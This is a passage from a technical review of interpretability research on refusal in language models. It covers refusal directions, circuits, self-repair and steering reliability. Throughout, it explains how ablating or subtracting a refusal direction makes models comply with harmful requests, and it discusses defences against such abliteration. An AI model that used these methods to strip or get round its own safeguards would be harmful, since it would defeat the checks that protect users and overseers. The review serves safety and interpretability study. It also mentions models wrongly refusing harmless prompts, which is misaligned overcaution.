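
$$r_A = c + t_A, \qquad r_B = c + t_B$$

and their cosine is 0.5. Suppose the network refuses whenever the component along $c$ exceeds 0.4, and $t_A$ and $t_B$ affect only the wording. Adding either vector to a harmless activation at 0 raises the core component to 1, so both cause refusal, in different styles.

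Now take a request of kind B, with activation $c + t_B$, and ablate the direction of $r_A$:

$$(c + t_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}(c + t_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}c + t_B - \tfrac{1}{2}t_A$$

The core component falls only to 0.5, and the network still refuses. On a request of kind A, the same ablation reduces the component to 0, and the network complies. This example fits the broad pattern, but it doesn't explain why most single-category directions had almost no effect in Gemma, even on refusals of a similar kind. Backup features might also preserve some refusals.

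To test the account, the researchers ranked latents in Gemma and Llama by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the models answered. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten latents generally increased refusal much as adding the category's full direction did, while adding random latents had a far weaker effect. Sums of the refusal latents resembled the category directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

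The size of the core is less certain. The researchers listed the 1,000 highest-ranked of 16,384 latents for each category, and report that 882 appear in all 11 lists at one layer of Gemma. This can't be right, because two of those lists share only 731. Even 731 is far more than the 61 expected by chance. But only a few latents are active at once, so lists this long may include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

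It is also unclear what the shared latents represent. The researchers used a language model to label each latent from the prompts that activated it most. That model labeled one latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given a mixture of prompts and "Unsupported modality request" when given prompts that asked for impossible tasks. This latent may be a general refusal feature, or the labels may mostly describe whichever prompts the researchers supplied.

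### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that refuses a request because it is harmful has to recognize the harm and then decline. The usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes these two steps. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless prompts it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one, although both contrast refusals with answers. The sample of wrongly refused prompts was small, but the result suggests that the usual direction captures more than refusal.

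Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two steps at different points in the text. A chat model normally receives a few formatting tokens between the user's request and its own answer. Activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the end of the formatting tokens. They found this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused.

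They then computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them when the harmfulness direction was added and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. Counting refusals alone might therefore not distinguish the two directions.

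To separate them, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't, so recognizing harm now required an affirmative answer.

| Request | Change to the activations | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
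| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Stays at "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays at "Certainly" |

This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the model still judges a request to be harmful after researchers suppress refusal. Subtracting the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless requests, so the subtraction may simply make affirmative words more likely. The last row of the table would look the same whether the model still judged the request to be harmful or had become more inclined to say yes.

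Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to accept harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the activations at the end of those requests remained almost as close to the harmful group as before. They report a similar pattern for the refusal representation. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed how later layers use these representations more than the representations themselves.

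But the harm signal isn't always intact when a model complies. Among harmful requests that the original models accepted, a classifier based on this signal flagged 94% as harmful in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2. Some of these requests may have succeeded because the model didn't detect the harm.

If a model stops refusing but still represents the harm, the intervention has broken the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The model no longer tends to refuse under the tested conditions, but much of what produced that tendency remains, like the detectors in the ten-detector network. Similarly, a model might stop flattering users about bad work but still represent which answer they would like to hear. To claim that a disposition is gone in the stronger sense of separable removal, researchers would have to check for these earlier steps as well as the behavior.

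Harm recognition may also vary more than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed more between categories than refusal directions did. In Qwen 2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other harmfulness directions, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Joad and colleagues found much lower cosines between some refusal directions, but the lowest mostly involve requests that a model declines for reasons other than safety.

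### When a model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain of thought can carry information that a change to the activations doesn't remove.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and steered it away from refusal by subtracting a direction. They varied what happened to the chain of thought:

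| Steering during the final answer | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Written earlier under steering | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning reinforces refusal and that the signal is distributed between the activations and the text. The last row supports this, since reasoning written under steering reversed 48% of refusals even without steering during the final answer.

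One direction reversed 94% of refusals when steering affected both the model's reasoning and its answer, as it would in ordinary use, where a model writes both in one run. Control became much weaker only when the researchers inserted reasoning from an unsteered run, which already contained the model's reasons for refusing. The results therefore don't show that reasoning models generally resist single-direction control.

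The 70% figure is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model complies without a chain of thought. Removing the reasoning may by itself account for some of the compliance. They also tested only one model and didn't remove particular reasoning steps to find out which ones cause refusal.

Even so, whether the model refuses can depend partly on the reasoning text it has already written, which is part of the input for every new token. This complicates any claim about where refusal is located, because a map of the network's layers and components would leave that text out.

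### Compactness can depend on training

Developers often train models to refuse in short, repetitive phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction. They fine-tuned three small models on longer refusals, which gave a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request and explained why. The training data also included ordinary answers to harmless requests.

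They then looked for the most effective direction in each fine-tuned model and removed it. The fine-tuned models still refused 91–97% of harmful requests, while the original models refused 14–21% after the same kind of removal.

The researchers take this to mean that the training spread refusal over more dimensions, but there are other possible explanations. They computed the directions from activations on the prompts, while the new refusals give neutral information before declining. The models may therefore now decide to refuse partway through the answer, and that decision could still involve only a few dimensions. A language model also scored the answers for safety, so an answer that gave the harmless overview and never declined might have counted as a refusal. And because the main comparison was with the original models, the extra safety training may have contributed as well as the longer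 refusals.

Removal also had larger side effects in two of the fine-tuned models. In the smallest, it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.6 to 54.4, compared with a drop from 60.9 to 59.6 in the original version of that model. This suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities, although the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model lost only half a point.

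*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) connects compactness more directly to the first words of refusals. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the activation changes from learning those words explained the refusal direction. When the openings were repetitive, the changes were concentrated in a few dimensions. More varied openings could spread the changes across more dimensions.

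Labunets measures the spread by stable rank. To calculate it, one finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of changes is largest, adds up the squared sizes along them and divides the sum by the largest one. If the squared sizes are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the stable rank is $10/9 \approx 1.1$, so the changes lie almost along one line. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it is 2.5. Refusals with a higher stable rank were harder to remove by ablating a direction.

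Both studies used small models, but together they suggest that a compact refusal direction results partly from how developers write refusals. A model trained on more varied refusals might behave much the same in ordinary use but respond very differently to ablation. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method intended to produce such a difference, in which researchers disable every refusal direction they have found so far and train the model to refuse without them.

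## Which parts of the network produce and use the refusal direction?

If a direction controls refusal, some parts of the network must write to it when a request is harmful, and some later parts must respond to it. In the ten-detector network, the detectors write to the direction and the threshold after layer 10 responds to it. Adding or ablating the direction doesn't show which parts write to it or which respond. Two studies from 2026 searched the network part by part for both, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that refusal is localized.

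### The parts that write the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that produce the refusal direction in four chat models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They removed the direction from the outputs of chosen parts before those outputs joined the residual stream, rather than ablating it in the stream itself. They counted all the attention heads in a layer as one part and the layer's MLP as another.

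The search began with an intervention on every part of the network before a chosen layer. The least important part was then removed from the intervention, one at a time, until removing another would have clearly weakened the effect. The effect was measured by how often the model answered harmful requests instead of refusing, relative to ablating the direction in the residual stream at one layer.

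| Model | Parts selected | Effect of the selected parts | Effect of all the other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88% | 2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 97% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 101% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 91% | 35% |

The other parts outnumber the selected ones in every model, but in Gemma and Phi they had almost no effect. If all the parts wrote similar amounts, they would have had the larger effect.

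Attention and MLPs also seem to play different roles. Attention made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. MLPs contributed less to that difference and tended to write along the refusal direction for both kinds of request, although two MLPs in Qwen wrote against it.

The selected parts may also be more specific to refusal. In Phi, removing the direction from every earlier part lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 22 points, while intervening on the selected parts lowered it by only 2. But the smaller intervention also changed only about half the entries in each part's output, which may explain some of the difference.

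### The parts that respond to it

Cheng and colleagues traced what happens after steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They worked with connections, each of which runs from the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later part. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the same text with and without steering. Everything before the steered layer is identical, so only later connections can differ.
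2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in the model's next token. The largest model has almost 200,000 connections, so the researchers used an approximation instead of testing them one by one.
3. Keep the connections with the highest scores, hold all the others at their unsteered values, and measure how much of the steering effect remains.

If $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one, the share that remains is

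$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}}{m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

For example, if steering raises the preference from −4 to 6 and the circuit alone raises it to 4.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 85%. Circuits with about 10% of the later connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen reached that level. The connections outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

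The difference-in-means vector and the two trained vectors could each work through the connections found for the others. When Cheng and colleagues compared the vectors' circuits at various sizes, roughly 90% or more of the connections in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one. The vectors therefore differed much more in direction than in the connections they worked through.

An attention head selects which tokens to take information from and passes that information on. Steering works mainly by changing the information the heads pass on. When the researchers fixed the selection of tokens at its unsteered values, steering lost only 9% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they fixed the information instead.

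These findings rule out the possibility that refusal is spread evenly across the whole network, with every part writing a little of the refusal direction and every connection carrying a little of it. If it were, no small selection of parts or connections would have worked, and the rest would have worked roughly in proportion to their number.

### How small is a third of the parts, or a tenth of the connections?

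Siu and colleagues' selected parts account for only 50–63% of the refusal direction, so the parts they left out write the remaining 37–50%. Removing the direction from those other parts had little effect, which a threshold would explain. In the ten-detector network, all ten detectors are identical, yet deleting six stops refusal and deleting the other four doesn't. The weak effect of removing the direction from the excluded parts therefore doesn't show that they play no role. In the real models, the contributions are moderately uneven, with a minority of the parts writing at least half of the direction.

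The choice of which parts belong to the group is also partly arbitrary, because at many steps several parts were equally good candidates for removal. When the researchers broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 parts appeared in every version of a model's group, while the others varied. In Phi, 8 parts were constant and 9 varied. The versions worked about equally well, so the method finds a stable core of parts but not a unique group.

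Siu and colleagues call their groups sufficient because intervening on them is enough to reproduce the steering effect. But the tests used the selected parts only to suppress refusal, not to cause it. In the terms used for adding and ablating directions, this is closer to evidence that the parts are jointly necessary. The 101% figure comes from a comparison with an intervention at one layer, so it doesn't mean that a subset outperformed the whole. Intervening on the selected groups achieved about 90–96% of the effect of removing the direction from every earlier part.

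Cheng and colleagues' figure of a tenth depends on which connections one counts. Most of the possible connections help attention heads choose tokens, which steering hardly affects. Leaving those out of the count makes the circuits look less sparse, as the following shares, calculated from the study's totals, show:

| Model | Share of all later connections | Share without those that guide the choice of tokens | Share of possible direct connections to the output |
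|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10% | 30% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 27% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 25% | 94% |

Each head or MLP has one possible direct connection to the output, so the last column implies that these circuits include about four-fifths or more of the later heads and MLPs, even though they use only some of the possible connections. Many of these heads and MLPs may contribute very little, but someone who wanted to cut refusal out of the later layers would find some of it in most of them.

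Random sets of connections carried little of the effect, so the choice of connections matters. But the study tested only refusal, so the connections may not be specific to it. A steering vector for something unrelated, such as formal language, might act through many of the same connections, in which case the circuit would be a general route from that layer to the output.

### How many entries of the vector matter?

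Steering vectors can also be sparse in a different sense, with only a few entries that matter. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each entry contributes to the change in behavior and set the least important ones to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of entries at zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

Beyond that point, removing more entries weakened the vector's ability to cause refusals more than its ability to suppress them. With only 9 of its 3,072 entries left, Llama's difference-in-means vector still suppressed most refusals when the researchers subtracted it. When they added it, the model refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector. If they had tested only subtraction, those nine entries would have seemed to control refusal completely.

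Cheng and colleagues could set the smallest 80% of the vector's entries to zero without losing much of the effect. Some sparsity of this kind is unsurprising. If a vector's entries are drawn at random from a bell curve, the largest fifth hold about 65% of the squared length, so a vector with only those entries still has a cosine of about 0.8 with the original. The importance estimates matter mainly because they allowed the researchers to remove more than 80% of the entries.

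Siu and colleagues' result is harder to distinguish from chance. They kept the 51–54% of the refusal direction's entries that hold 95% of its squared length, and retained about 97% or more of its effect. They take this as a sign that refusal is concentrated in particular entries of the residual stream. But the direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one, since the largest 55% of entries in a vector drawn from a normal distribution also hold 95% of its squared length.

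As a control, they rotated the direction at random and again kept only its largest entries, which reduced the effect to between 0.6% and 11%. But a randomly rotated direction is just a random direction, so it would probably have failed even with all its entries.

Even a very sparse vector wouldn't imply a compact implementation, because any number of parts can write to or read from each entry.

### Does the model refuse the same way without steering?

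The circuits that Cheng and colleagues found carry a vector they injected, so the model may use other connections when it refuses a harmful request by itself. If someone added the direction after layer 10 of the ten-detector network and traced its effect, they would find the threshold but none of the detectors.

Circuits found by subtracting the vector from a harmful request are probably closer to those the model uses without steering than circuits found by adding it to a harmless request. Subtraction cancels a signal the model has produced, so its effect should travel partly along connections already in use, whereas addition creates a signal that wasn't there. Cheng and colleagues combined both cases, but circuits found from only one case mostly worked too, which suggests that the routes overlap.

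Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, started from unsteered models instead. He paired sensitive prompts with similar ordinary ones and swapped the activations of individual attention heads between them. The sensitive topics included political censorship as well as harmful requests. In each of three models, one head in the middle layers stood out among the candidates. Frank calls these heads gates because disabling them weakened 10 of the 14 later heads he tested across the three models.

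In Qwen3 8B, the gate head ranked only 292nd out of 1,152 heads by its direct contribution to the output, so a search for the largest contributors would have missed it. Cheng and colleagues steered both this model and Gemma 2 2B at layers after the gate, so their circuits couldn't include it. Siu and colleagues' search for components that write the refusal direction agrees better with Frank's results. In Phi-4-mini, the gate appears to be in one of the two attention layers they selected out of 14, although this match could be chance.

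Frank found gates where refusal seems to begin, but they had small effects. Swapping a gate's activation removed between 1% and 8% of the gap between paired prompts. With the gate disabled, Phi still refused all 30 test prompts, and disabling 26 heads across several layers only reduced the number to 18. Other parts of the network may compensate for the disabled heads.

A direction that makes a model refuse when added can also differ from how the model's activations change when it refuses. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They added a harmfulness direction in the middle layers at every token the model generated, and it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted. When the model refused, its activations changed almost perpendicularly to that direction at every layer, and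 the change was largest near the output. When the researchers added the direction on only one forward pass, its effect disappeared before the last layer.

Kompella and Mahajan attribute the late change mainly to the final layer's MLPs, which push toward refusal, and its attention, which pushes against it. When they halved the attention output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted. Editing the individual heads that seemed responsible had no effect. They observed the perpendicular change and the fading effect in only one model, but they found a similar opposing pair in a second.

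*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also reports that a small fraction of attention heads suppress refusal in reasoning models. Whether a model refuses may therefore depend on these heads as well as on the components that promote refusal.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) separates heads that detect harm in the request from heads that write the refusal. It identifies the detectors by how strongly their attention shifts to a harmful word. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, steering hardly changed attention patterns, so an injected vector may cause refusal without this detection step, or the model may already have completed the step before the steered layer. Researchers could test how much steered and unsteered refusal overlap by blocking the connections found under steering while an unsteered model reads harmful requests, then checking whether it still refuses.

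## Do other parts of the network compensate when a part is removed?

Phi-4-mini still refused most test prompts after Frank disabled 26 attention heads, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. When they remove one component, later components change their outputs, which offsets part of the effect.

Self-repair can mislead researchers whether or not an ablation stops the behavior. If removing a component has little effect, it may still be important, because other components may have compensated for the loss. If the ablation stops the behavior, components that were inactive during the test, like channel B in the two-channel network, may still be able to produce it. Anyone who claims to have removed a behavior separately from others has to rule out such backup components.

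### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the model's top answer, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. Its total effect is the amount the score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the change run through the rest of the network. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of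 information.

Later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that adds 10 points might appear to add only 3 when ablated. The response was also quite predictable from the removed layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92% of the variation across prompts at layer 23 of 32.

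Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for removed parts because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so something else must be able to cause this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues describe two arrangements that would produce this compensation. In one, a backup stays inactive while the main component works and takes over when that component fails. In the other, which they call erasure, a later component cancels part of what an earlier one adds. Suppose the earlier component adds 1 to a score and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If a researcher removes the earlier component, the later one has nothing to cancel, and the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. This looks like 70% repair, although no component has taken over the removed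 one's work.

### Why self-repair is noisy

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers in one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in models from several families while the models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the expected loss that doesn't appear:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

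If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably had no single clear explanation.

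One of the causes they found is simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

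Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$, and removing the head subtracts $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because the measurements are noisy.

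Erasure accounts for another part of the compensation, and a few neurons often do much of the erasing. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer offset 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible differed between prompts, so a researcher couldn't identify them once and switch off the same ones for every prompt.

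Some heads may also be real backups. On this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If researchers remove that head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job. Rushing and Nanda tested this on the name-completion task with Mary and John. When they gave the backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backups started copying names too. But heads that do certain basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

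Partial self-repair can make ablation understate a component's effect, but researchers can usually still identify which components matter, because a few tend to matter far more than the rest. Self-repair is a more serious problem for someone who wants to delete a behavior, because they also have to deal with whatever remains of it.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether factual statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted.

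In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons that strongly affect the verdict, which they call the core. Instead of deleting the core, they changed its activity by measured amounts. They express each amount as a dose $\lambda$. If $m$ is the midpoint between a core neuron's activity on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activity on the other statement minus its activity on the current one, then the neuron's activity at dose $\lambda$ is

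$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and for the true statement $\Delta$ is $2 - 6 = -4$, so the activity at dose $\lambda$ is $4 + 2\lambda$.

| Dose on the true statement | Activity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | The neuron's normal value |
| 0 | 4 | No information about which statement it is |
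| −1 | 2 | The value from the false statement |
| −2 | 0 | The result of setting the neuron to zero |

Researchers often ablate a neuron by setting it to zero. Here, doing that on the true statement would push the neuron's signal well past its value for the false one, rather than remove it. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of +2, twice the normal signal. Other standard methods, such as substituting an average value, also give doses that depend on the data and that researchers didn't choose. This may be one reason measurements of self-repair vary so much.

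### Counterweights and relays

The researchers then looked at directions later in the network, most of them the outputs of single neurons, that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". To measure a direction's contribution $E$, they replaced its activity with its value on the paired statement and measured how much the model's preference for the right verdict over the wrong one dropped. $E$ is positive if the direction normally increases this preference and negative if it decreases it.

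For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the statement, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. The direction is called a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, because it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, because it works against the core.

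One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes words such as "false". On true statements, its own term is −0.404 and its $\gamma$ is −0.399, which gives these predictions:

| Dose on the core | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the unmodified model, the neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by 0.77. Based on the straight line, removing the core's signal (dose 0) shrinks this effect to about 0.40, which restores about 0.4 of the preference. The effect reaches zero at dose −1. At doses below −1, the neuron raises the preference for the right verdict, but the core's values are then outside their natural range and the straight line no longer holds.

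### Released opposition or a backup?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the network only appears to repair itself, because removing a part releases an existing opposition. Similarly, a car that loses engine power slows down less than expected if the driver also takes a foot off the brake, even though no second engine has started.

The researchers' main evidence is the shape of the response. A backup that switches on should stay at its resting level until the core's signal falls far enough, and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to even a small change. The researchers fitted lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the range over which the direction's contribution varied. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well, so a backup that comes on gradually remains possible.

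The weights provide separate evidence that the connections exist before anyone intervenes. Without running the model, the researchers measured how well the core's output lined up with the input each later direction responds to. This alignment predicted the relative sizes of $\gamma$ fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models (1 would mean identical order), but it didn't predict whether a direction was a counterweight or a relay. The base models contained the same counterweights, so chat training didn't create them.

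Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A direction counted if its slope differed reliably from zero, so some of the 68 fit a straight line poorly. For the median direction in each model, the line explained 82–91% of the variation. The researchers chose directions connected with words about truth, and a different selection might contain fewer counterweights.

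The claim that there is a single explanation is too strong. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. But Ahmad's team moved the core's activity toward its value for the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that deletion does shorten it and that rescaling matters in that case. They also tested the dose law on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where it held for seven of the ten heads they could test. All seven were counterweights, and the law doesn't explain the other three.

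After the main component is removed, a backup can still produce the behavior, but a counterweight can't, because it only suppressed the main component. Either one can make an ablation have less effect than expected, so a small effect is not, by itself, evidence of a backup.

### How much do one or two neurons carry?

The core neurons are also some of the clearest evidence for partial localization. Each of the four models has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, but the core is a single neuron in Llama and a pair in the other three. When the researchers replaced the core's value with its value from the opposite statement, the total preference for the right verdicts fell by 52.7% in Llama and by 53.9% to 56.6% in the other models.

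Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core carrying more than half of the effect. However, swapping the core both removes its signal and supplies evidence for the wrong verdict. If the core carried all the information about the statement, swapping it would fully reverse the model's preference, a change of 200%. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change, removing the signal without reversing it would reduce the preference by only about 26–28%. After the full swap, all four models still favored the right verdict on average. Much of what determines the verdict therefore lies elsewhere in the network.

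The researchers also measured a factual judgment from a single token rather than a disposition. A model that can label a statement false may still agree with a user who believes it, so the task doesn't show whether directions for truth also control honesty. Refusing or flattering can take many sentences and depend on many features of a request, so there is no strong reason to expect one or two neurons to matter as much for those behaviors.

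### Refusal features that start out inactive

Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction after every write to the residual stream, so later components could compensate only along other directions. The models mostly stopped refusing, which suggests that any such compensation was weak on the requests tested.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for compensation among sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B by searching for sets of latents whose removal stopped refusal. They found that 77 of 110 latents in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on requests where they seemed to matter.

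Setting an inactive latent to zero shouldn't change anything. But when the researchers ablated only the active latents, the ablation worked on about 38% fewer requests in Llama and 64% fewer in Gemma. They infer that removing the active latents caused the inactive ones to switch on and compensate. The inactive latents must have switched on, or including them couldn't have made a difference. It is less certain that they restored refusal, because the researchers counted an ablation as successful only if the answer contained harmful content, so some of the failures may have been garbled answers.

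In Llama, there is also reason to doubt that these latents are backup detectors of harm. About 72% of them became active on the marker that opens every text. Each token in such a model receives information only from the tokens before it, so the user's request cannot affect activations at this marker. The latents that became active there were responding to the ablation in earlier layers. They could still influence refusal, because later tokens can draw on the marker, but this looks more like a side effect of the intervention than a second system for recognizing harm. Rushing and Nanda warn of such effects, since an ablation can produce internal states that no input would.

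The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better. Its latents became active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity on the opening marker. Prakash and colleagues also artificially increased the latents' activity while the model answered harmless questions. A small increase led Gemma to describe meditation as potentially harmful, and a larger one led it to call meditation illegal and decline to answer. The same test in Llama only made the model repeat the word "no". At least some of Gemma's dormant latents can therefore push the model toward refusal, although this doesn't show that they normally serve as backups.

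The number of dormant latents also depends on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their latents. A different autoencoder might divide the same activity into fewer or more pieces, so the figure of 1,656 dormant latents is not a count of separate backups.

### Leaving out one layer

In a small, informal replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment, a researcher tested for redundancy between layers. The researcher gave 100 harmful requests to one Llama model with 8 billion parameters and counted refusals mainly by matching keywords. The researcher computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of the model's 32 layers and ablated all 32, each at its own layer. Refusal almost disappeared, even when the researcher left layer 12 untouched, although layer 12 had the largest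 effect when each layer was ablated alone.

The experiment doesn't establish the researcher's conclusion that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The residual stream carries layer 12's output into layer 13, so if the directions at the two layers are similar, ablation at layer 13 removes layer 12's contribution anyway. Leaving layer 12 out of the ablation would then make little difference, even if no other layer could replace it.

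A more direct test would block only what layer 12 writes along the refusal direction and measure what the later layers write along it. In the ten-detector network, each remaining detector would still write 0.1. If a real model compensates, some later layers should write more than they did before.

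## How consistently does one direction work across behaviors and prompts?

Ablating a single direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Directions for many other behaviors are much less reliable. Steering with them often works on average, but on some prompts it can have no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

Suppose researchers steer a model toward two behaviors and measure how much its preference for the intended answer changes on each of five prompts. These numbers are invented:

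| Prompt | Change for behavior A | Change for behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two behaviors look equally steerable on average, but the direction for A helps on every prompt, while the direction for B has the opposite of the intended effect on two prompts out of five. We would expect A's consistent result if the model uses that direction to control A. The effect of B's direction depends on something else about the prompt, so that direction can't simply be the model's control for B.

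### Prompts on which steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation prompt by prompt. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about an AI's personality, opinions or attitude to risk. They tested the vectors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

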